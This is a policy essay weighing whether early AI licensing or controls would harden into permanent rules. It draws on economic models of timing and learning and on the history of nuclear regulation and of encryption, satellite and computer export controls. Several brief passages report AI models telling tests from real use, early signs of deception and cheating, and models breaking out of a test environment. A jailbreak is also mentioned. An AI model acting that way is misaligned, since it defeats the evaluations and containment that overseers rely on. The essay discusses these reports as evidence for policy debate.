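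Finally, a crisis may produce worse law than Congress would write with more time. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. But after the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, Congress passed a law in 1962 that made companies prove their drugs were effective, and few people regret it. For AI, the nearest example is the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic after a report of one jailbreak. That case supports the prediction that officials with no suitable law will improvise, although the formal controls ended within three weeks.

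### Learning from time and learning from use

How long to wait depends partly on how people find out whether AI is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has many industries that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some industries will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology only when

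gain from using it now > (chance that it is dangerous) × (yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss if stuck with it)

In the model's illustration, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if it is, and half of the industries can't switch back after adopting it. Each year without a disaster makes danger less likely, and after 20 such years the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent. Society should therefore start with the industries where misuse would do least harm and add the rest as it gains confidence. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology grows faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Private companies would adopt too quickly, since they don't bear all of the harm. One remedy in the model is a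 "regulatory sandbox" that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous industries for a fixed period.

Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most questionable assumption is that people learn about the danger over time, however little they use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that people discover harms only by using the technology.

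Suppose using an AI system for one period brings a benefit of 1, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the system is dangerous and also does harm of 3. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But in Gans's model, full use also reveals whether the system is dangerous. Society then stops if it is, and otherwise gets the next period's benefit, which is worth 0.54 on average today if people discount the future by a tenth. This outweighs the expected loss in the first period, so it is worth using the system at once. With these numbers, immediate full use is worthwhile up to a 49 per cent chance of danger if society can stop, but only up to 21 per cent if it can't.

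In *Quasi-Option Value*, the economist Hanemann (1985) had pointed out the same problem with Arrow and Fisher's original result, which assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land.

Gans is probably right about harms such as lost jobs or worse schooling, which appear only once many people use a system and which governments can respond to gradually. The argument applies least well to the dangers that motivate licensing. Publishing a model that can help make a pathogen can't be undone, and learning of the danger through use would mean learning of it from an outbreak. Laboratory tests aren't fully reliable either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that testers may miss a dangerous ability because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

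Both models also treat a period without accidents as evidence of safety. But Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. A safe record is even weaker evidence for AI, because each year's systems differ from the last. Five safe years with AI systems that couldn't design a pathogen would be very little evidence that a system that can design one is safe.

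### A worked comparison

A simple model shows how the lists fit together. The government can impose binding controls now, or wait and impose them only if AI proves severely dangerous. The numbers are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that AI proves severely dangerous | 0.1 |
| c | Immediate cost of early controls | 5 |
| s | Chance that nobody can remove them later | 0.5 or 0.8 |
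| B | Benefit then lost if AI proves safe | 100 |
| d | Chance that harm comes before late controls could work | 0.3 |
| L | Size of that harm | 2,000 |

If early controls work, the government should regulate early when

c + (1 − p)sB < pdL

The left side is what society loses by acting early, including the benefits it misses if AI was safe all along and the controls stay anyway. The right side is the harm that occurs before late controls can stop it. With these values, the right side is 0.1 × 0.3 × 2,000 = 60.

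If s is 0.5, the left side is 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 50, and early controls are better. If s is 0.8, the left side is 77, and waiting is better. The two choices are equal at s = 0.61. Two people who agree on everything else could therefore disagree about licensing because one thinks Congress usually repeals bad rules and the other thinks it almost never does.

Often, though, the permanence of controls matters less than the level of danger. With the other values unchanged, regulating early is better whenever p is above 15 per cent, even if the controls can never be removed, and waiting is better whenever p is below about 0.8 per cent, even if they can be removed completely. Whether controls can be undone changes the answer only between those limits. This fits Richard Ngo's observation that much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger.

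The result also depends heavily on whether early controls work. If they prevent only half of the early harm, the right side falls from 60 to 30, but the left side stays the same. Early controls are then the better choice only if s is below 0.28, so they no longer are at s = 0.5. This is a serious problem for the case for licensing, because regulators know least at the start about which rules work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "entrenching ineffective interventions" among the risks of acting too early.

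But the formula favours waiting too much in one respect, because it assumes that a government that waits will never impose lasting controls on safe AI. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it would impose them anyway, perhaps after a frightening but minor accident, and they would be just as hard to remove, early regulation adds only 70 per cent of the original loss. The break-even for fully effective controls then rises from 0.61 to 0.87.

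### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In September 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard", because laws written without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed California's frontier AI bill, SB 1047.

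A common reply appeals to the Rio Declaration of 1992. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the declaration does not let states use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. This does not settle the question, because opponents of licensing deny that licensing is cost-effective.

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from appearing. Developers know the most about their own systems but have reasons not to write down what they find. Casper and colleagues quote a guide warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help an opponent in court. A government that waits for proof may therefore wait a long time and learn of the danger only when something goes wrong.

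They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose fifteen measures, such as registering frontier models, documenting security, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States had fully adopted one.

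The historical part of Casper and colleagues' case is less convincing. They print calls for more evidence about tobacco, climate change and AI side by side and invite readers to guess which is which. The wording is very similar, but by 1965 scientists already had good evidence that smoking caused cancer. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also complain that the article did not disclose the business interests in AI of five of the seventeen researchers. It should have disclosed them, but the omission doesn't make its argument wrong.

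The evidence has since grown. In February 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", referring to early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. Later that year, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. These events strengthen the case for rules on testing and security more than the case for rules on biological weapons.

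The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and the other researchers also called for a registry, testing and incident reports, although Casper and colleagues object that these proposals gave regulators no particular role. Bommasani's group later urged policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus, in a *Science* article described in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. The two camps still disagree mainly about whether the law should compel companies to supply the evidence.

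Casper and colleagues answer the slippery-slope objection by arguing that if process rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because the information they produced persuaded policymakers, and a democracy should not need protection from information. This is a good answer for incident reports and risk assessments, but a weaker one for their proposal that developers document where their computing clusters are. Such a list contains no evidence that AI is dangerous, and it carries the same risk of later misuse as gun registration in Volokh's example.

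### Cheap steps first

Many people in this dispute would accept a compromise in which governments take small, reversible steps now and impose binding rules once there is evidence of danger. Alexander takes this view of Plan A. Collingridge also preferred decisions that would be easy to correct if they proved wrong.

The worked example can test this. Suppose that registration, reporting and a staff of government testers impose a loss of 1 unit on society, and that society would lose 10 units rather than 100 if these measures stayed in place after they were no longer needed. Suppose also that they reduce the chance of harm arriving before binding controls from 0.3 to 0.2, because officials would already know whom to regulate and how. The table gives the total expected loss under each policy, including the harm it fails to prevent.

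| Chance that controls can't be removed | Wait | Binding controls now, fully effective | Binding controls now, half effective | Cheap steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 23 | 53 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 77 | 107 | 48 |

Cheap steps do best in the second and third rows and beat waiting in every row. Their results also depend much less on whether anyone can remove the controls. But imposing binding controls at once is better if they would be fully effective and fairly easy to remove. Cheap steps help only if they bring binding controls sooner. Otherwise, they are slightly worse than doing nothing.

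*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research on investment. A small first step counts as a real option only if the investor has a credible right to act later, can lose only a limited amount, and will face a meaningful decision about whether to continue. A reporting law easily fails the first condition, because officials may learn that a model is dangerous but have no power to stop it. Congress must then pass a second law while the companies lobby against it, and the reporting will have saved little time. Congress could grant that power in advance and limit its use to defined evidence of danger, as Transformer has proposed, but then part of the binding law would exist from the start. A register of chips may fail the second condition, because officials could misuse it.

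The compromise could be an adjustable limit on scaling instead of a jump from reporting to licensing. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that cares less about a technology's harms than the public does, or gains more from its success. People learn about the technology both by using it on a larger scale and by waiting, but the regulator doesn't know how much the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from a speed limit that caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. A company that goes slower than the limit does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes, and its caution also benefits the public.

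Slowing down could also give researchers time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats how productive that research would be as the main unknown. If researchers make little progress during a pause, the public waits longer for AI's benefits and faces about the same danger afterwards.

The speed limit's main attraction for AI policy is that the regulator has no reason to abandon it later. It is the only rule with the same worst-case guarantee for which Koh and Sanguanmoo could prove this. But the model has one company, no foreign rivals and a regulator who can enforce the limit perfectly. It also assumes that the regulator wants what the public wants, and so will raise the limit when the news is good. An agency that worried more about being blamed for an accident than about losing AI's benefits might keep the limit low even then.

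## Have nuclear controls been loosened after they were imposed?

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry whose regulator stayed too cautious for too long. In the familiar account, American officials added safety rules until nobody could afford to build a reactor, and the rules then became impossible to remove. Tabarrok's complaint about a "worse than stagnant" industry draws on this account, as do many warnings against licensing AI.

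The account treats the rules, the cost of complying with them, and the industry's capacity to build as one thing. A regulator can repeal a rule within a year or two, but plants may still cost nearly as much as before, perhaps because the rule added little to the cost or because the people who knew how to build plants have retired.

### The end of the atomic monopoly

The earliest American nuclear controls were much stricter than licensing. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all the fissile material and the plants that made it. Officials could not share reactor technology even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. In August 1954, Congress passed a new Act that let private companies own and run reactors under licence and let the government cooperate with other countries.

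By then the monopoly protected much less. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear one in 1953, and Britain was building a nuclear power station. American companies wanted to enter the business, and President Eisenhower had offered in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology with the world.

The rollback was incomplete. Companies had to lease their reactor fuel from the government until Congress let them own it in 1964, and the secrecy rules on Restricted Data stayed in force. Permission to build reactors also wasn't enough to create an industry. Companies held back until Congress limited their liability for accidents in 1957, and utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers only in the mid-1960s, after General Electric and Westinghouse had offered to build them at a fixed price.

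Reactor licensing, which opponents of AI regulation cite as the start of a slippery slope, therefore began as a loosening of stricter controls. This is a counterexample to the idea that governments never give up control of a dangerous technology. It is less reassuring about weapons, which the 1954 Act left under government control.

### How reactor rules tightened

Regulators tightened the rules for power stations throughout the 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to review the environmental effects of new plants much more thoroughly. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that damaged the safety systems, and the NRC later wrote detailed fire rules. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, minor equipment failures led to a serious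 accident because the operators lacked the information and training to understand them, and deliberately shut off an essential safety system. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and required changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans.

The physicist Bernard Cohen called this process "regulatory ratcheting" in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option*, after the wrench that tightens a bolt but never loosens it. He cited an estimate that new requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41 per cent, the concrete by 27 per cent and the piping by 50 per cent. Changes made during construction added further costs, because crews had to tear out finished work and wait for new drawings while the utility paid interest on its loans. Cohen thought ratcheting had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation.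 He blamed political pressure from a public that overestimated the danger of radiation.

The principle of "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, is often cited as part of the ratchet. Regulators set a maximum dose of radiation for workers and the public, and ALARA requires operators to go further below it where they reasonably can. It follows from the linear no-threshold model, under which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is entirely safe. Every reduction in dose therefore lowers the risk a little, so there is always more that operators could do.

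The word "reasonably" is supposed to limit how much protection operators must add. In its cost-benefit analyses, the NRC has valued avoiding one person-rem (one rem of radiation to one person) at roughly $5,000. A shield that spares a hundred workers one rem each is then worth $500,000, so an operator should install it at $300,000 but not at $1 million. If engineers find a way to make the $1 million shield for $400,000, it becomes reasonable and the operator has to buy it. Some of the savings from better technology then go into extra protection instead of a cheaper plant. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey says that keeping doses low was a fair idea but that in practice the standard forced companies into ever stricter measures.

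In the 1970s, economic conditions changed as well as the rules. After the 1973 oil crisis, electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had planned for, and borrowing became expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The collapse in orders began about five years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have caused it.

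### What drove up the cost

The broadest evidence on costs comes from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank. They collected figures for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built worldwide. They compared "overnight" costs per kilowatt of capacity, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built in one night.

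In the United States, reactor construction costs began to climb well before the Three Mile Island accident. Among reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, costs rose from about $600–900 per kilowatt to $1,800–2,500, in 2010 dollars. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost even more, up to about $11,000 per kilowatt. In France, costs rose by only a few per cent a year, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

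That conclusion is consistent with American regulators being at fault but doesn't establish it. The seven countries also differed in who built the plants, how many designs they used and how well they managed construction, and comparing national trends can't separate these causes.

The same journal published two replies in 2017. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that early demonstration reactors had distorted the trends, and that leaving out interest hid much of what buyers paid. Alexander Gilbert and colleagues made similar criticisms about financing and overruns. If a utility spends $5 billion evenly over the construction period and pays 8 per cent interest, a plant that takes five years to build has cost $6.1 billion by the time it opens, and one that takes twelve years has cost $8.2 billion. The overnight cost, which excludes interest, is $5 billion in both cases.

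Lovering and colleagues answered that overnight cost, which excludes interest, is the better measure for comparing countries because interest rates vary for reasons unrelated to building. They are right about that, but the objection still matters for the ratchet. Rules that change during construction do much of their harm through delay, and a comparison without interest will understate that harm.

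Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined why American plants became more expensive to build in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). They calculated how changes in materials, labour and design affected the cost of each component. Indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The researchers attributed roughly 30 per cent of the whole increase to safety requirements. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and about a third of that increase was due to safety rules. Much of the rest came from falling productivity. At recent plants, workers installed materials up to thirteen times more slowly than the industry had expected.

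The 30 per cent is probably too low, because safety rules can also reduce productivity. When a welder waits two days for an inspector's signature, the delay looks like poor management in the data. Eash-Gates and colleagues also start in 1976, after several years of tightening, so their figures don't directly contradict Cohen's. As a rough calculation, if the cost of a plant quadruples and safety rules account for 30 per cent of the increase, abolishing them would still leave the cost at 3.1 times the original, and the plant would be less safe.

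### South Korea

South Korea began by importing reactors in the 1970s, then adapted an American design and built it repeatedly. One state-owned utility managed the programme and rarely stopped building for long. Lovering and colleagues found that costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008, or 2 per cent a year.

South Korea achieved this without writing lax rules of its own. Many of its technical standards came from the United States along with the reactors. Builders could meet them more cheaply because they used the same design and many of the same crews and suppliers from one plant to the next, so a rule may add much less work to a later plant than to the first.

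The South Korean case has weaknesses as evidence. The cost figures came from the Korean industry, so outsiders can't easily check them. In 2013 prosecutors charged about a hundred people over safety certificates that suppliers had forged for reactor parts, so compliance sometimes cost less than it should have. South Korea was also a military dictatorship when it started the programme, and opponents of a plant had little chance to delay it in court. The American rules may have been affordable on their own but expensive when combined with lawsuits, dozens of separate utilities and a different design at almost every site.

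### The loosening of 2024 to 2026

The NRC began to limit its own tightening of the rules in 1985, when it adopted a rule against imposing most new requirements on existing plants unless a substantial gain in safety justified the cost. It introduced the combined licence in 1989. Neither change led to a quick revival in reactor construction, and the NRC approved no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012.

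Congress tried again with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed on 9 July 2024. Nearly everyone in both parties supported it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it called for more efficient licensing and regulation. The *ADVANCE Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) also covers the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews and the list of countries trusted with nuclear know-how. The act didn't only loosen controls, since another section covers the denial of certain domestic licences on national security grounds.

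On 23 May 2025 President Trump went much further with Executive Order 14300. He told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in eighteen, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. He also gave it at most eighteen months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor of any type. A February 2025 order had already required the NRC to send its rules to the White House for review, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*.

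In March 2026 NRC officials still expected to meet the final deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May the agency had finished five of 27 planned rules. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), a tracker by a group that supports new reactors, shows that by September the NRC had postponed its most important rules to early 2027.

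| Rule | What changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Optional licensing route for advanced reactors | Final in March 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Most cases take about a year, the simplest six months | Final in October 2026 |
| Demonstration reactors | Applicants can reuse government test data | Final in October 2026 |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reviews concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues | Final rule announced in November 2026 |
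| Aircraft impact | Requirement to assess an airliner crash expires | April 2027, unless the NRC extends it |
| Security | Revised requirements for plants | Proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | ALARA ends | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 553-page overhaul | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |

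Part 53 began before the order, under a 2019 law. The rulemaking took nearly six years, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. The NRC added Part 53 as a lighter route and kept the older, heavier one available to applicants.

Some of the other changes met resistance. The NRC first tried to put an expiry date on the aircraft rule without a full round of public comment, but objections forced it to delay. The rule will now lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC consults the public and extends it, for up to five years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026). The September tracker listed the change to the Advisory Committee as a "rescission" of its functions. The committee's chairman supported the final version, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines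 Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The NRC has also abandoned plans to tighten its rules. In February 2026 it dropped three proposals on the security of nuclear waste, at least one of which dated from 2007, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). This is evidence against a ratchet, since a stricter rule went unfinished for eighteen years.

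Congress has since added to the reforms. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026) announced that Trump had signed a broad permitting law on 3 December 2026. The law includes four nuclear bills. In July, a House subcommittee approved six such bills by voice vote. Democrats warned that their support depended on protecting the NRC's independence, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House subcommittee advances six nuclear bills to streamline NRC licensing* (2026).

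The next president could revoke Trump's order as easily as Trump signed it. Two Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis and Tom Cotton, have therefore proposed writing nuclear orders from May 2025 into law in the U.S. Senate's *Strengthening American Nuclear Energy Act of 2026* (2026). Final NRC rules are harder to reverse because a later commission would have to repeat the rulemaking process.

### Radiation rules and power for AI

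The government wants more reactors partly to supply electricity for AI. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object that the government is weakening nuclear safety to benefit a few companies. AI developers have asked for five to fifty more gigawatts by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and takes too long to develop, so Guerra and Khlaaf argue that no honest licensing process could meet the demand in time. They argue that the public would face more radiation risk without a clear benefit.

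They criticise the eighteen-month limit because it applies even to designs with no safety record. They also object to Trump telling the NRC to consult the Energy and Defense Departments on radiation limits, since both departments want AI to advance quickly and may lack the expertise. The Energy Department has its own pilot programme for reactors that don't need an NRC licence, and it promises those designs a fast track to an NRC licence later.

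ALARA is the clearest test of their argument. The NRC's proposal would replace it with specific precautions that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the agency is only "removing the ambiguity" and that exposure limits will stay the same. The limit for the public is 100 millirem a year, about ten chest X-rays. The industry's trade association expects plants to keep doses low anyway, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that parts of the proposal could permit higher doses in some cases, though still below the cap. Brumfiel also reports an exception that would let some workers receive higher doses in special circumstances, which seems to conflict with Nieh's assurance about limits.

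Guerra and Khlaaf are more convincing on the science than Trump's order. Trump called the linear no-threshold model unscientific without offering a tested replacement, but the main international bodies on radiation still support it. But this doesn't show that ALARA is worth its cost, because a person can accept that small doses carry small risks and still prefer a fixed standard to an obligation with no clear end. Guerra and Khlaaf also give too little weight to the benefits of nuclear electricity, which can replace coal and gas no matter who uses it.

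Their objection to political control is stronger. In a letter by Nieh (2026), the NRC refused Senator Patty Murray's request to extend the 45-day comment period on the radiation proposal. An agency under orders to finish by a fixed date has little reason to look for objections. If it removes a useful rule along with ten useless ones, the mistake may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

### Rebuilding an industry

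Critics of nuclear regulation sometimes add that the damage is permanent, because lifting the rules can't bring back the engineers, welders and suppliers who left. Their main evidence is two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which the NRC approved in 2012 under the streamlined combined licence. The owners expected to spend about $14 billion and finish by 2017, but the reactors cost about $35 billion and opened in 2023 and 2024. Builders started with an unfinished design, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors, went bankrupt in 2017. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned two reactors of the same design that year after spending about $9 billion.

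Regulation also contributed to the trouble at Vogtle. The NRC's 2009 aircraft rule, which is now due to expire, obliged Westinghouse to redesign the building around the reactor. But most of the problems arose because the industry had barely built a reactor in thirty years. There are signs that it can relearn how to build them. The Energy Department estimated that the second Vogtle reactor cost about 20 per cent less to build than the first.

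Looser licensing saves little money on a plant as large as Vogtle. The NRC estimated in 2023 that Part 53 would save industry and the agency between $53.6 million and $68.2 million for one applicant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. That is less than 0.2 per cent of what Vogtle cost. The saving could matter a great deal to a start-up with a small reactor and no income. A shorter review also reduces interest, which may be worth more than the saving in fees.

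Small reactor projects have moved quickly since the 2025 orders. Brumfiel (2026), in *Red, white and glowing blue*, reports that the company Valar Atomics switched on an experimental reactor in the Utah desert on 18 June 2026, a little over a year after Trump set a goal of three new ones. The Tennessee Valley Authority received a permit to build the country's first small modular reactor after a 14-month review, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). Both are good signs for the speed of approval, but much weaker evidence about whether American companies can build commercial plants at a price that utilities will pay, which will take years to find out.

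So the claim of permanent damage is too strong, but recovery is slow and expensive, and repealing rules is only a small part of it. How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of control. Nuclear skills disappeared because almost nobody used them for a generation, whereas a licensing law that still let companies train new models would keep their staff and suppliers at work. A ten-year ban on frontier training would be a closer parallel, although developers abroad might preserve the skills, and the United States could then hire those developers.

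### How long loosening took

| Control | Began | Loosened | Years | What brought the change about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government monopoly on reactors | 1946 | 1954 | 8 | Foreign competition and companies that wanted to build |
| Government ownership of reactor fuel | 1946 | 1964 | 18 | A growing private industry |
| Separate construction and operating licences | 1954 | 1989 | 35 | Long delays in the 1970s and 1980s |
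| Aircraft-impact assessment | 2009 | 2027, if the NRC doesn't extend it | 18 | The 2025 executive order |
| ALARA | About 1975 | 2027, if the NRC adopts its proposal | About 52 | The 2025 order and demand for electricity |

These cases disprove the strict ratchet claim that controls never loosen. They can't be used to estimate how long controls typically last, because the table leaves out those still in force. Private reactors have needed a licence for 72 years, and for 80 years Restricted Data has been classified from the moment it is created.

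A weaker version of the ratchet fits the record well. Regulators added most of the costly reactor rules within about fifteen years, and another forty years passed before a president ordered a general review. An accident gives officials an immediate reason to add a rule, but few people notice when a rule keeps a reactor from being built, and an unbuilt reactor has no owner to complain. Controls loosened in 1954 and again in the 2020s, when powerful people badly wanted the technology and feared that foreign rivals would get ahead.

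Frontier AI already has those advantages. Its developers are rich, it has many customers, and American politicians often talk about China. A licensing law for AI would probably face pressure to loosen much sooner than the reactor rules did. This should reassure people who fear permanent controls, but supporters of licensing have reason to worry, because the same pressure could remove rules that were preventing a disaster.

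## Have export controls and AI rules been rolled back?

American export controls on encryption software, satellites and computers are a better test than nuclear power of whether commercial pressure loosens rules. Like frontier AI, these products had rich exporters and customers all over the world, whereas nuclear power had few buyers and a frightened public. The United States loosened all three sets of controls, though loosening the satellite rules took more than fifteen years. Controls on AI have changed much faster, several within months, and some have come back almost as quickly.

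### Encryption

For most of the Cold War, the United States treated encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, as a munition. Companies needed the State Department's permission to sell encryption programs abroad. From 1992 they could get quick approval for programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values and a 128-bit key has more than 10^38. Netscape therefore made a web browser with 128-bit encryption for Americans and a 40-bit version for everybody else. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days.

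President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods in November 1996. Exporters still needed licences for the strongest products. In January 2000 the department dropped most of the remaining restrictions, letting companies sell retail products with keys of any length to private customers in most of the world after a single technical review.

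In 1999 the White House faced pressure from several directions to loosen controls on encryption exports. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so foreign customers had many alternatives. More than 250 members of the House, a majority, co-sponsored a bill to free exports. In May a federal appeals panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who argued that the First Amendment protected his right to publish encryption source code without a licence. The White House announced its new policy that September. These pressures came too close together to tell which mattered most.

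Some effects outlasted the rule. Many web servers kept accepting the weak "export-grade" keys, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

Controls on encryption software are the closest precedent for controls on model weights, because both restrict files that are easy to copy. Such controls are hard to defend once good alternatives are available abroad. But anyone could run an encryption program on a home computer, so the government could not control the hardware instead, as it can with frontier models.

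### Satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Congressional investigators later concluded that two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had given China knowledge useful for missiles while helping it investigate launch failures. Clinton had moved commercial satellites off the munitions list in 1996, but Congress put them back on 15 March 1999 through the annual defence authorisation act and took away the president's power to move them again.

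European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms regulations. According to a widely quoted industry figure, the American share of the world satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for American manufacturers, estimated in 2012 that the rules had cost them $21 billion in sales between 1999 and 2009.

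Neither figure is a reliable measure of the damage. The fall in market share is measured from four years before Congress acted, and it includes the effects of the telecommunications collapse and European government support. Operators also order only a couple of dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a few orders can change the shares considerably. Companies surveyed for a 2014 Commerce Department study attributed $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales over four years to export controls, or $250 million to $500 million a year. The association's estimate of roughly $2 billion a year is four to eight times as high, even though the companies surveyed had an interest in blaming the rules. Some loss is still very likely, since European manufacturers wouldn't have redesigned their satellites without good reason.

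The Defense and State Departments reported in 2012 that most communications satellites could safely leave the munitions list. In the defence act signed in January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to move them. Most returned to the Commerce Department's list on 10 November 2014, though companies still can't export them to China.

### Computers

Officials used to decide whether a computer needed an export licence by its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, civilian customers in countries such as China and Russia could buy computers rated up to 7,000 without a licence. By early 2002 the limit was 190,000, about 27 times as high, having doubled roughly every fifteen months.

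The limit rose quickly, but computers were improving at a similar pace, so the control stayed about as strict relative to the best machines on sale. The government kept raising the limit mainly because ordinary machines kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac as a weapon because its speed put it over the limit for dozens of countries.

Congress slowed the process with a 1997 law that made the president wait 180 days after announcing a higher limit. Computers became roughly 30 per cent faster in that time. In 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days. That December the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because customers could link uncontrolled machines together into a more powerful one.

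Officials raised these limits because people could already buy fast computers. They had not found that the computers were less useful for designing weapons. A regulator could raise an AI threshold for the same reason, which would loosen the rule without making the public any safer.

### Controls that stayed

The Export Administration Act of 1979, the statute behind American controls on dual-use goods, expired in August 2001 because Congress couldn't agree on a replacement. President Bush declared a national emergency over the lapse and kept the controls in force under a law on emergency economic powers. He and his successors renewed that emergency every year.

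Congress replaced the statute with the Export Control Reform Act, part of the defence act that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The new Act has no expiry date, so it gave export controls a permanent legal basis after seventeen years under emergency powers. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still listed Bush's 2001 order among its legal authorities, along with Clinton's 1996 order on encryption.

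Patent secrecy has lasted longer still. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can bar an inventor from publishing or patenting an invention if a government agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. The number of orders in force fell from over 6,000 at the end of the Cold War to under 5,000 in the early 2000s, then rose to around 6,000 in the early 2020s. The inventors are scattered, they can't discuss what they have lost, and no large industry lobbies for them.

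### The 2023 order and its return

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office.

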